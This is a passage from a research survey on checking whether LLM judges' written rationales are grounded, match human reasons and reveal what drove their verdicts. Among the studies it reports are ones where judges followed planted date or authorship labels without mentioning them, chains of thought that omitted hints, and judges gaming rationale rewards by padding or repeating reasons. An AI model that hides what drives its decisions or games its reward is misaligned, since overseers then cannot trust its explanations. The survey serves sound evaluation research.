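and the score is $S_{\text{dec}} = (1 + B(v))/2$. Each midpoint counts for or against the verdict, and each half-width is a penalty for whatever remains unknown. With the same weights and a verdict of A:

| What the verified claims establish | Correctness | Clarity | $B$ | $S_{\text{dec}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is more correct | 1 | [−1, 1] | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.6 |
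| A is more correct, and both are equally clear | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A is more correct, but B is clearer | 1 | −1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Nothing, because the correctness claim proved unsupported | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | −0.6 − 0.4 = −1 | 0 |

The rationale with the unsupported claim still reads "A is more correct, so I choose A", which would pass any of the consistency checks, but it gets no credit here. Ignoring clarity lowers the score exactly as much as admitting that B is clearer, so a judge can't raise its score by omitting the loser's strengths.

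The overall score is the geometric mean, $(S_{\text{snd}} S_{\text{cov}} S_{\text{dec}})^{1/3}$, so it is zero if any part is zero. The good version of the clinical rationale scores about 0.72.

### How well the scores work in practice

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answers 6.62 hours, while Response B makes a conversion error and answers about five minutes. Two sampled judgments chose A, but the rationale for one described B's five minutes as "factually correct" and preferred A mainly for its presentation. That rationale scored 0.23 for soundness and 0.50 for coverage, while the other, which identified the error, scored 0.94 and 1.00. Both got full marks for decision support.

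This is a little surprising, since a false claim about correctness is supposed to widen the interval and reduce the support. The conclusion about correctness may not have depended on the false claim in the graph. The result isn't isolated, however. Sun and colleagues damaged 2,000 judgments in three ways and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.05.

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
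|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented observations, same conclusions | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

When the observations were invented, the decision support score fell in fewer than a fifth of cases. In the worked example, it drops to zero because the verifier rejects the premise, but the measured scores often don't show this drop. The soundness score detects most of these cases, which is a good reason to keep the scores separate when diagnosing a judge.

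The combined score also fell in about 17% of cases when the researchers added a true, minor advantage of the losing response to the rationale, and in about 21% when they added true but irrelevant details. Neither addition should lower the score.

A more basic weakness of coverage is that it relies on a model to list the issues. Sun and colleagues compared the lists from several models with reference issues for 500 human-annotated examples. GPT-4o-mini, which they chose for its low cost, found only 29% of the reference issues, and GPT-4o found 30%. Of the issues GPT-4o-mini listed, 32% were in the reference. Some of the mismatch may come from people and models dividing up the issues differently, but a rationale could easily get no credit for a good point that isn't on the list.

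### Training judges on the scores

The scores can be useful for training even if they are noisy. For each comparison, Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. When some verdicts were right and others wrong, they paired the best judgment with the worst. When all eight were right, they paired the best rationale with the worst if their scores differed by more than 0.25. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to prefer the better judgment in each pair.

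Adding the all-correct pairs to training on verdicts alone made the judge's verdicts more accurate, even though these pairs carry no information about which verdict is right. The share of comparisons that the judge got right in both response orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9% on the benchmark RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. Agreement with human reasons also rose on a third benchmark, HelpSteer3-Atomic.

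Non sequiturs in the rationales fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, but generic claims of correctness without concrete evidence fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%. A claim such as "Response A is more accurate" doesn't tell the reader what is inaccurate about B. But it is hard to penalise if A really is more accurate, because it is true, supports the right verdict, and may partly match an item on the list of issues.

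### Editing the evidence

A rationale may match the evidence by luck or habit. For example, if a judge model's output always includes a complaint about missing detail, that complaint will often be correct. One way to test for this is to change the evidence and check whether the rationale changes with it.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a judge's rationales were grounded in the evidence, using 1,000 pairs of responses. They minimally edited one response in each pair to change an important issue, then had the judge write a new rationale. They measured how often the new rationale updated the assessment of that issue and how often it repeated a claim that the edit had made false.

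| Judge | Updated the assessment | Repeated an outdated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 64.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 87.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 93.4% | 7.3% |

The figures for Qwen before training add up to more than 100%, so some of its rationales presumably did both. For example, a judge might note that B now gives the right duration but later criticise it for giving the wrong one. Measuring only the updates would miss such contradictions.

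If a rationale repeats a claim that no longer matches the edited text, that is strong evidence that the judge wasn't using the text in front of it, but a claim that changes with the text is weaker evidence of how the judge reached its verdict. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response might choose A over the shorter B and cite a wrong duration in B. After someone corrects the duration, the judge could cite a different flaw and choose A again. Its rationale would have changed with the evidence, even though length decided both verdicts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses do not establish that the rationales reflect the model's latent decision process.

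### Requiring the right reason

Researchers can plant a known fault in a text and count the judge's verdict as a success only if the rationale correctly explains that fault. They then don't have to verify every other claim in the rationale.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had GPT-4o write pairs of answers, one correct and one with a planted error, such as a fabricated fact or an omitted qualification. When a judge chose the correct answer, another model decided whether its rationale identified the relevant error or criterion or merely restated the verdict. On a subset of hard pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales identified the error or criterion 83.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 44.4%. Because this measure covers only correct verdicts, a judge that is seldom right could still score well, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy.

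In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) applied a stricter check to one kind of error, citing a document that a newer one has replaced. They used 48 cases in which a newer RFC, one of the numbered documents that specify internet standards, had replaced an older one. The judge was shown both documents and an answer that cited one of them, and had to choose a reason for any objection from a fixed list. A faulty answer counted as caught only if the judge chose as its reason that the cited document had been replaced.

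The stricter rule hardly changed how many faulty answers strong judges caught when they saw both texts. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43 under either rule, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 38 to 37. The rule made a large difference on correct answers. Claude, Gemini and the smaller Gemma 4 26B each objected to between 19 and 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current document, but never because they thought it was out of date. Counting every objection would have wrongly suggested that these judges often mistook current documents for outdated ones. The rule also mattered more when the judge saw less of the evidence. In a pilot where Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for 11.

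Much larger drops appear in an appended case study on Indian rooftop-solar regulations. When a catch counted only if the model gave the right reason, the catch rate fell from 62% to 33% for Qwen 2.5 14B and from 76% to 24% for Gemma. But Shah and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive only, because their answer key failed its quality checks. Human reviewers disagreed with the key's outcome on 18 of 60 cases and accepted only 57% of the supposedly correct answers they checked.

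The automatic scorer in the case study also agreed with a human on only 35 of 50 replies (70%), below the planned 95%. The scorer had followed the written rule in all 15 disagreements, so Shah and colleagues conclude that the rule is hard for people to apply. Most of the disagreements were about whether the judge had named the wrong clause or given the wrong reason. Anyone who adopts right-reason scoring should probably test the rule on a few dozen replies first.

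A judge can also give the right reason for rejecting an answer but give the same reason where it doesn't apply. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it raised the same kind of objection to 43 of 48 matched controls, which cited the same documents as of a date before they were replaced. Without these controls, it would have seemed to be detecting outdated documents when it was objecting to old documents in general.

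A well-grounded reason can still be wrong if the evidence is incomplete. Shah and colleagues removed half the entries from a record of replacements before giving it to the judges, so it listed some replaced documents as "in force". On those 24 documents, Gemini's catches fell from 23 to 1, GPT-5.5's from 23 to 9, Claude's from 17 to 9 and Gemma's from 13 to 0, even though the judges could still see both texts. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't restore any judge to its earlier level. If a judge had written "the record shows no replacement", a claim checker would have labelled it supported. In most of these cases, though, the judge approved the answer without recording any finding, so a checker had nothing to label.

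## Comparing a judge's reasons with human reasons

A rationale can be true and fit its verdict but still leave out the most important reason. For example, a judge may correctly reject the clinical summary and correctly criticize its clumsy abbreviations, but not mention the two extra days of azithromycin, which a pharmacist needs to know about. A third kind of automated check tests for this fault by comparing the judge's reasons with a reference rationale, a set of reasons that people or a stronger model gave for the same decision.

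The comparison can measure recall, the share of the reference's reasons that also appear in the judge's rationale, and precision, the share of the judge's reasons that also appear in the reference. Mikhailov and colleagues take a similar approach, using an NLI model to measure how strongly the judge's rationale entails each sentence of the human one, and how strongly the human rationale entails or contradicts each sentence of the judge's. Other researchers mostly use a language model to match the reasons.

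### MetaJudge: counting the human reasons that a judge finds

MetaJudge, which Wang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team released in February 2026, measures recall. Its main test set, HelpSteer3-Atomic, comes from HelpSteer3, a collection of response pairs with experts' preferences and written comments. GPT-5 rewrote the experts' comments on each pair as a list of atomic reasons. It included only specific faults in the responses and left out repeats and points on which the experts conflicted. Wang and colleagues kept pairs with three to seven reasons, checked 93 lists by hand and found them true to the comments. The test set has 1,000 pairs, with an average of 4.4 reasons per pair, divided equally among general conversation, code, science and mathematics, and languages other than English.

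A judge taking this test lists five reasons, the most important first, and then gives its verdict. Another model compares the judge's reasons with the human ones and scores each match from 0 to 1. A full match has to include the key details. Calling a response illogical without saying where earns nothing. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason. For one pair of responses, the total is

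$$S = \max_\pi \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score for matching human reason $i$ with judge reason $j$, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching. Agreement with human reasons over $N$ pairs is then

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

where $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons for pair $k$.

In the advertisement example, the experts listed four points. The rejected response was too long, omitted the product name and included hashtags, and the preferred response didn't mention playing in advance. o3 found all of these except the hashtags, so it scored 3/4, while o3-mini scored 0/4. Because one of the points is a fault in the preferred response, a judge that only praises its choice can't get full marks.

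Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best scored only about 0.4 for agreement with human reasons. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than models whose verdicts were about as accurate. o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two had similar accuracy.

A judge can score 0.4 without 60% of its reasons being wrong, because the lists combine comments from several experts and a judge that gives five reasons can't match every item on a list of seven. Two experts working separately would presumably also score below 1.0, and without knowing their score it is hard to say how far 0.4 is from human performance.

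The researchers call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the phrase usually describes a model that behaves well in training because it has a different goal and expects good behaviour to protect it. Nothing in o3-mini's praise for emoji suggests such a strategy. The praise looks much more like a shortcut that happened to lead to the right answer.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the matching model, Qwen Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, the judges' scores barely changed ($R^2 = 0.983$). They also tested the judges on 207 creative-writing pairs with reasons from different annotators, and the rankings were similar (a rank correlation of 0.85). So the ranking of judges seems fairly stable. But two matching models can agree and both be too lenient, so their agreement doesn't show that a person would accept the matches. Averages over many pairs can also be stable when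 individual matches are unreliable.

### R-Align: right verdicts that fail on their reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each rationale a pass or fail. Its meta-judge, a model that grades another judge's output, identifies the deciding factors in the reference rationale and checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly names them. A rationale fails if it is vague, misses the key error or invents a fault.

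Let $\hat{l}_i$ be the judge's verdict on pair $i$, $l_i$ the correct verdict, and $v_i$ equal to 1 if the rationale passes and 0 if it fails. Spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts whose rationales fail:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(\hat{l}_i = l_i \wedge v_i = 0)}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(\hat{l}_i = l_i)}$$

The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right:

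$$\text{F-Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{I}(\hat{l}_i = l_i \wedge v_i = 1)$$

Fidelity is therefore accuracy multiplied by one minus spurious correctness. Despite the name, it measures agreement with a reference, not process faithfulness.

These are some of the results on HelpSteer3. The last two rows are versions of Qwen3-14B that Lai and colleagues trained as judges.

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
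|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5% | 20.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

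Accuracy varies by less than six points here, while fidelity varies by 43 points. Lai and colleagues also report that models do better when they reason at length first. This holds for GPT-5 and Claude, but the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had more spurious correctness than the chat version on all three benchmarks.

The share of correct verdicts with flawed reasons depends heavily on how a study defines "flawed". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), another Alibaba group, also used HelpSteer3 in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF). They counted a rationale as flawed if its overlap with the core human arguments was 0.5 or less on F1, which combines precision and recall. By that rule, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had flawed reasons, compared with 12.4% by R-Align's rule.

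### Does fidelity predict what a judge is good for?

Lai and colleagues began with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same chat model. The chat model improved when trained with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed even as its reward kept rising.

The chat model's reward depended only on the judge's verdicts, so the judge's poor reasons are more plausibly a symptom than a cause. A judge that favors bulleted lists may still pick the right response on a benchmark where the better response often contains such a list. But a chat model in training can produce as many bullets as the judge will reward.

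Lai and colleagues correlated benchmark scores with the average performance of the resulting chat models across all the judges they used for training. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity, depending on the benchmark, and only 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

These figures are based on about seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, affects them a great deal. It had unremarkable accuracy, the lowest fidelity and the worst chat model, so including it weakens the correlation for accuracy and strengthens the one for fidelity. For the other six judges, the published averages give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but by a much smaller margin. All six are versions of two base models, and Lai and colleagues had trained two of the six judges to score well on fidelity.

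### Training judges on reference rationales

A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so training that rewards only correct verdicts will reinforce many bad rationales. In R-Align's experiments, such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 by 1.4 points, but also its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. The effect was less consistent for the smaller Qwen3-8B, whose spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose slightly on the other two benchmarks.

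Wang and colleagues found a similar decline with MetaJudge. After training on verdicts alone, agreement with human reasons fell from 25% to 21%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

Both teams changed the reward so that a judge needs a right verdict and matching reasons. In R-Align, the judge gets 1 if its verdict is right and its rationale passes, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues multiply two rewards:

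$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

Here $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other factor is average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for good results near the top:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P_k\, \mathbb{I}_k$$

$\mathbb{I}_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human reason, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge lists five, three of which match. The reward is $(1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75$ if the matches come first and $(1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 \approx 0.36$ if they come last.

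With this reward, agreement with human reasons rose from 25% to 37%. On the creative-writing pairs, which differ from the training data, it rose only from 24% to 25%, although training on verdicts alone reduced it to 17%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning what HelpSteer3's experts tend to mention. The reward also improved verdicts, with Qwen3-14B scoring 79.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 70.0% after training on verdicts alone.

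R-Align's training reduced Qwen3-14B's spurious correctness to 29.2%. A chat model trained with this judge averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the verdict-only judge. The untrained Qwen3-14B had higher fidelity than the verdict-only judge, but the chat model it was used to train had a slightly lower average, 59.1. This small difference goes against the idea that fidelity always predicts usefulness.

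Judges also learned to exploit these rewards:

- When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons alone, the judge's verdicts stopped matching its own reasoning.
- When the RM-NLHF researchers rewarded recall, the judge listed too many reasons, and its benchmark results got worse.
- When they switched to F1, the judge eventually began repeating the same reason. They then told the model that did the matching to check for repeats.

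Average precision has a similar weakness, since extra reasons at the end of the list cost nothing.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently tested MetaJudge's reward by retraining two models with it and averaging their verdict accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| MetaJudge's reward | 65.9% | 66.6% |
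| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The large advantage over training on verdicts alone didn't reappear, but the comparison was uneven. MetaJudge's reward depends on human reasons, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs, while the verdict-only method used all of them. Roughly equal accuracy from a fifth of the data is arguably a good result. The practical problem is that most preference data comes without reasons.

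EnGRICH tries to stretch a small supply of human reasons. One model learns from the 12,000 pairs to write a short checklist for any pair of responses. A second model compares the judge's rationale with each item and labels it as a match, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of each, the score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A false statement about a point therefore lowers the score more than omitting the point. A judge that matches three of four checklist items scores $6/7 \approx 0.86$ if it omits the fourth and $6/8 = 0.75$ if it gets the fourth wrong. MetaJudge gives no credit in either case, so it doesn't penalize a false claim more than an omission.

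### Good reasons that the reference leaves out

People can prefer the same response for different reasons. Both MetaJudge and R-Align count a valid reason as a failure to match if it isn't in the reference.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One response suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, a minister in Thatcher's cabinet. GPT-5, acting as the judge, objects that the response suggests Howe and overlooks Douglas Hurd, who was also a minister. This objection is reasonable, but it isn't among the three human reasons. One expert had noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the model that prepared the list of human reasons discarded the remark as extraneous.

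GPT-5 still got a perfect recall score because its other three reasons matched. But the training reward for its list of four would be only 0.81, because the point about Hurd came second. A judge trained this way would learn to move such points down the list or drop them.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge the problem in principle but argue that it matters less in practice. They say that strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have low spurious correctness, and that good judges therefore tend to converge on the same logic. This argument has some merit, because if most preferences had many equally good reasons, strong models from different companies would presumably fail more often.

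However, the convergence may be partly due to how the references were made. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference had only labels, so Lai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro which response was better and had it explain why. For the third benchmark, HelpSteer3, Gemini instead combined comments from human experts. Strong models matched the HelpSteer3 references less often. GPT-5 with thinking had 11.7% spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, compared with 3.4% and 6.9% on the other two, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking shows the same pattern. This is what one would expect if models agree more readily with a model's reasons than with people's, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

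The references are also rationalisations, because Gemini was instructed to support the label whatever it was, and to cite tone, brevity or formatting if there were no material differences. If the label is wrong, the reference will be a convincing argument for the wrong response. And if the reference cites a bulleted list as a strength, a judge that chose the response for its bullets will pass, although R-Align is supposed to detect such superficial reasons.

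Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, graded other judges against them and was also one of the judges tested. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three benchmarks (5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%) and the highest fidelity on two. It may be the best judge, but a model's reasons are likely to match a reference that it wrote, and graders may also favour their own outputs more generally. Using a different company's model for each role would have made the ranking more convincing.

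Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's grading against human annotators, who compared 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales with the references. Gemini's decisions agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.90. Approving every rationale would have scored about 0.75 if the annotators passed 60% of them, as Gemini did on the whole benchmark. But the sample is small and covers one judge on HelpSteer3, the only benchmark whose references come from human comments. The annotators judged only whether each rationale matched its reference, so their agreement with Gemini is not evidence that the references are right.

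### Grading with and without a reference

A meta-judge can instead assess the rationale directly. RM-NLHF compared the two approaches on 49 rationales labelled by hand as correct or flawed. Each model in the table either assessed the rationale directly or measured its F1 overlap with the core human arguments.

| Grading model | Without a reference | With human reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
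| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

Human reasons helped every model, and helped the weaker ones most. This makes sense because recognising that two texts make the same point is easier than finding the point. GPT-4o mini's 27% is well below chance, perhaps because it approved most rationales in a sample where most were flawed. The sample had only 49 items, so the gap for Gemini amounts to nine rationales. The result is still a good reason to collect human explanations when the only available grader is a small model.

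A reference can't establish that a rationale is grounded, though. Sun and colleagues, whose DeCert system works without references, point out that a rationale can resemble the reference and still rely on unsupported claims. Suppose a judge writes that the clinical summary gives the wrong duration and leaves out the allergy, but the summary does list the allergy. If the reference mentions only the duration, the rationale still scores full recall. R-Align's meta-judge is supposed to fail invented reasons, but it would have to detect this one without help from the reference.

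A match with human reasons also does not show that those reasons drove the verdict. If o3-mini chose the second set of advertisements for its emoji and heading, as it said, its rationale was process-faithful, but MetaJudge gave it zero. A judge that made the same choice for the same reasons, but wrote that the other response exceeded the limit and omitted the product's name, would have scored 2/4. Training on reference rationales may teach a judge to look for the same faults as people do, and the gains in accuracy suggest that it partly does. It could also teach the judge to write the reasons people would give while still choosing for other reasons, such as an emoji.

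## Testing whether the rationale reveals what drove the verdict

Researchers have to experiment on the judge to find out what drove its verdict, because human experts and meta-judges see only the text of the rationale, which doesn't reveal the cause.

Researchers usually test this by keeping the texts the same and changing a cue, which is information unrelated to the texts' quality. In the clinical example, a researcher could run the judge twice on the same notes and summary, naming a senior doctor as the summary's author in one run and a student in the other. If the verdict changes, the change in named author presumably caused it, because nothing else was different. The researcher then checks whether the rationale mentions the named author.

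| | The rationale cites the label | The rationale doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes | The judge is biased, but its rationale reports the bias | The rationale omits something that affected the verdict |
| The verdict stays the same | The rationale may cite a reason that made no difference | This cue reveals no fault |

A judge that accepts a summary "because a senior doctor wrote it" is a bad judge, but its rationale may still be process-faithful. A judge that ignores the label saying who wrote the summary may have other unstated reasons for its verdict, such as a preference for long summaries. Because researchers can test only the cues they think of, these experiments can show that a rationale omits a reason but can't establish that it is complete.

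Chance can change a verdict too. Researchers usually set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely token each time. Even then, any edit to the prompt can change a close decision, so it helps to include a label that nobody expects to matter and measure how much the verdicts change.

### Labels that change verdicts without appearing in rationales

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Below each pair, they added a sentence for each text that gave it either a date (1950 or 2025) or a source (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown). They then swapped the labels and ran both judges again. The prompt asked for a choice, then a brief reason.

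GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. The paper calls this 30-point difference the "verdict shift rate" and defines it as the share of verdicts that flip. But flips in opposite directions cancel out in this difference, so 30 is the minimum number of the 100 verdicts that changed. Gemini's shift was 16 points. When the labels instead attributed one answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source, GPT-4o's shift was 18 points. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its rationales.

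*The Judge Who Never Admits*, a follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table below shows the results for dates and education. Shifts are in percentage points, and the other columns give the share of rationales that mention the label.

| Judge | Shift towards "2025", stories | Date mentioned, stories | Date mentioned, factual answers | Shift towards "educated", stories | Education mentioned, stories | Education mentioned, factual answers |
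|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 0% | 8 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 0% | 19 | 3% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 46% | 35 | 6.5% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 57% | 74 | 13% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 0% | 65 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 46 | 5.5% | 7% |

All six models are fairly old. GPT-4o's date results are the same in both papers, so the second study extends the first more than it replicates it. Some of the effects are very large, though. Claude 3 Haiku's choice between two stories depended mostly on which one was supposedly from 2025, and its rationales never mentioned the date.

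The gender and ethnicity labels are a useful control because they had no consistent effect. They produced shifts of up to about 8 points in either direction. Several effects of authorship labels on factual answers are only 4 to 7 points, which could easily be noise with 100 pairs, although shifts of 30 points or more could not be.

The mention rates cover all the rationales, not just those whose verdicts changed. This makes no difference when the rate is zero. But Qwen mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales for factual answers, and we can't tell from that figure whether the date mattered in those cases. Qwen also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, although that label shifted its choices by only 3 points. A judge can therefore mention a cue that had little effect, as well as omit one that had a large effect. The mention rate among changed verdicts alone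 would be more informative.

The second paper concludes that judges are more biased, and less likely to disclose it, when they assess creative writing. It reports an average shift of 23% on stories and 18% on factual answers. However, its individual results for stories average closer to 20%, and the pattern depends on the cue. Dates affected five of the six judges more on factual answers than on stories, while authorship labels generally mattered more for stories. Dates may matter more for factual answers because they can be a reasonable clue to whether a scientific explanation is obsolete, if the judge can't check the science. But a judge that uses the date this way should still mention it.

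There is stronger evidence that judges mention labels less often when they assess stories. Gemma's date effect was similar on the two tasks, at 37 points on factual answers and 31 on stories, but 46% of its rationales mentioned the date on factual answers and none did on stories. A judge that mentions its biases on factual questions may therefore not mention them on other tasks.

### Five ways to label the same two summaries

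Tapwal and colleagues also looked at whether labels change the rationale when the verdict stays the same. They tested five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used two paraphrases of a summary, both by the same language model, so that neither deserved to win. There were five conditions:

- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** one label names a language model and the other an older program that extracts sentences.
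- **Flip:** the two labels swap places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge gives a verdict with the flipped labels, then sees the original ones and judges again.

(For the paraphrases, "truth" is only a name, since a language model wrote both.)

Outcome anchoring is the movement of verdicts towards the summary that the label favours. Let $F$ be the rise in the share of verdicts for that summary compared with the blind condition, $O$ the rise for the other summary and $T$ the rise in ties, with any fall counted as zero. The score is

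$$\frac{F}{F + O + T}$$

Judges that gave a verdict directly scored 1.00 with the "truth" labels. The score is a ratio, so a judge could get 1.00 by always deferring to the labels or by changing only one verdict in a hundred, if that change was in the favoured direction. The same judges scored about 0 with flipped labels. A judge that simply trusts labels should follow false ones too, so it isn't clear how the labels affected the verdicts.

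Rationale anchoring occurs when a judge's explanation differs from the one it gave in the blind condition but its verdict is the same. One measure compares each explanation with descriptions of the two labels and counts how often the favoured label's description is the closer match. This rate was highest for Mistral 7B, at about 43%, and was 10% or less for three of the judges. It is hard to say whether these rates are high or low without a comparable figure for explanations written with no labels.

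The other measure is how far the explanation drifts from the blind one:

$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

Here $\cos(x,y)$ is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two explanations, which is 1 when the representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Tapwal and colleagues report an average drift of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that judges substantially rewrote their explanations. Under their formula, however, that much drift requires a cosine similarity between −0.50 and −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should have a clearly positive similarity, even if they share few phrases. The published figure may be something else, such as the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines. In two other experiments, the reported drift was 0.08 to 0.28, which is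 much more plausible.

The paper also reports no confidence intervals or repeat runs with different random seeds, as its authors acknowledge. Its experimental design is probably more useful than its exact numbers.

### Fixing the evidence before the scores

Tapwal and colleagues' proposed remedy, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge commit to its evidence before it chooses:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It gives no verdict.
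2. The notes are now locked, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes.
3. The scores add up to a verdict, and the justification has to refer to the notes.

The largest effect was in the reveal-after condition. When the judges gave their verdicts directly, they changed 76% to 85% of them after seeing the corrected labels. With the protocol, they changed only 5% to 22%. Asking the judges to consider the same four criteria without locking any evidence hardly helped, and they still changed 76% to 82%.

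Part of this improvement probably comes from ties. In the blind condition, judges using the protocol called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie, while judges that answered directly almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, so this is a gain. But a judge also has less reason to change a tie than an arbitrary choice of winner. The locked notes also limit how much a later label can affect the verdict, more or less by design. It would be useful to know how the protocol performs when one summary is better, and how often judges change their verdicts when asked again without any correction to the labels.

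The protocol also helped when the cue was in the text itself. The researchers padded one summary with redundant sentences or rewrote it in a more confident tone. The share of verdicts for the altered summary then rose by 4 to 11 points with direct verdicts, but by at most 2 points with the protocol. Using the four criteria without locked evidence led to more bias than direct verdicts did, with increases of 8 to 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as fluency lets the judge reward an assertive tone. A more structured rationale can therefore look more rigorous even when the verdict is more biased.

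A simpler remedy for labels is to remove them before the judge sees the texts. The protocol's prompt shows the labels while the judge writes its notes, so they can still influence what it quotes.

### Is a rationale unfaithful if it omits the cue?

Researchers disagree about what it means when a label changes the verdict but the rationale doesn't mention the label. Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. For example, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. The common reading is that the chain of thought is unfaithful.

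In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain of thought may only be incomplete. An explanation in words has to compress a large computation, so it will leave out some of the influences on the answer. They gave three small models hints, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", that always pointed to an answer the model hadn't chosen. When each model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought omitted the hint at least 80% of the time.

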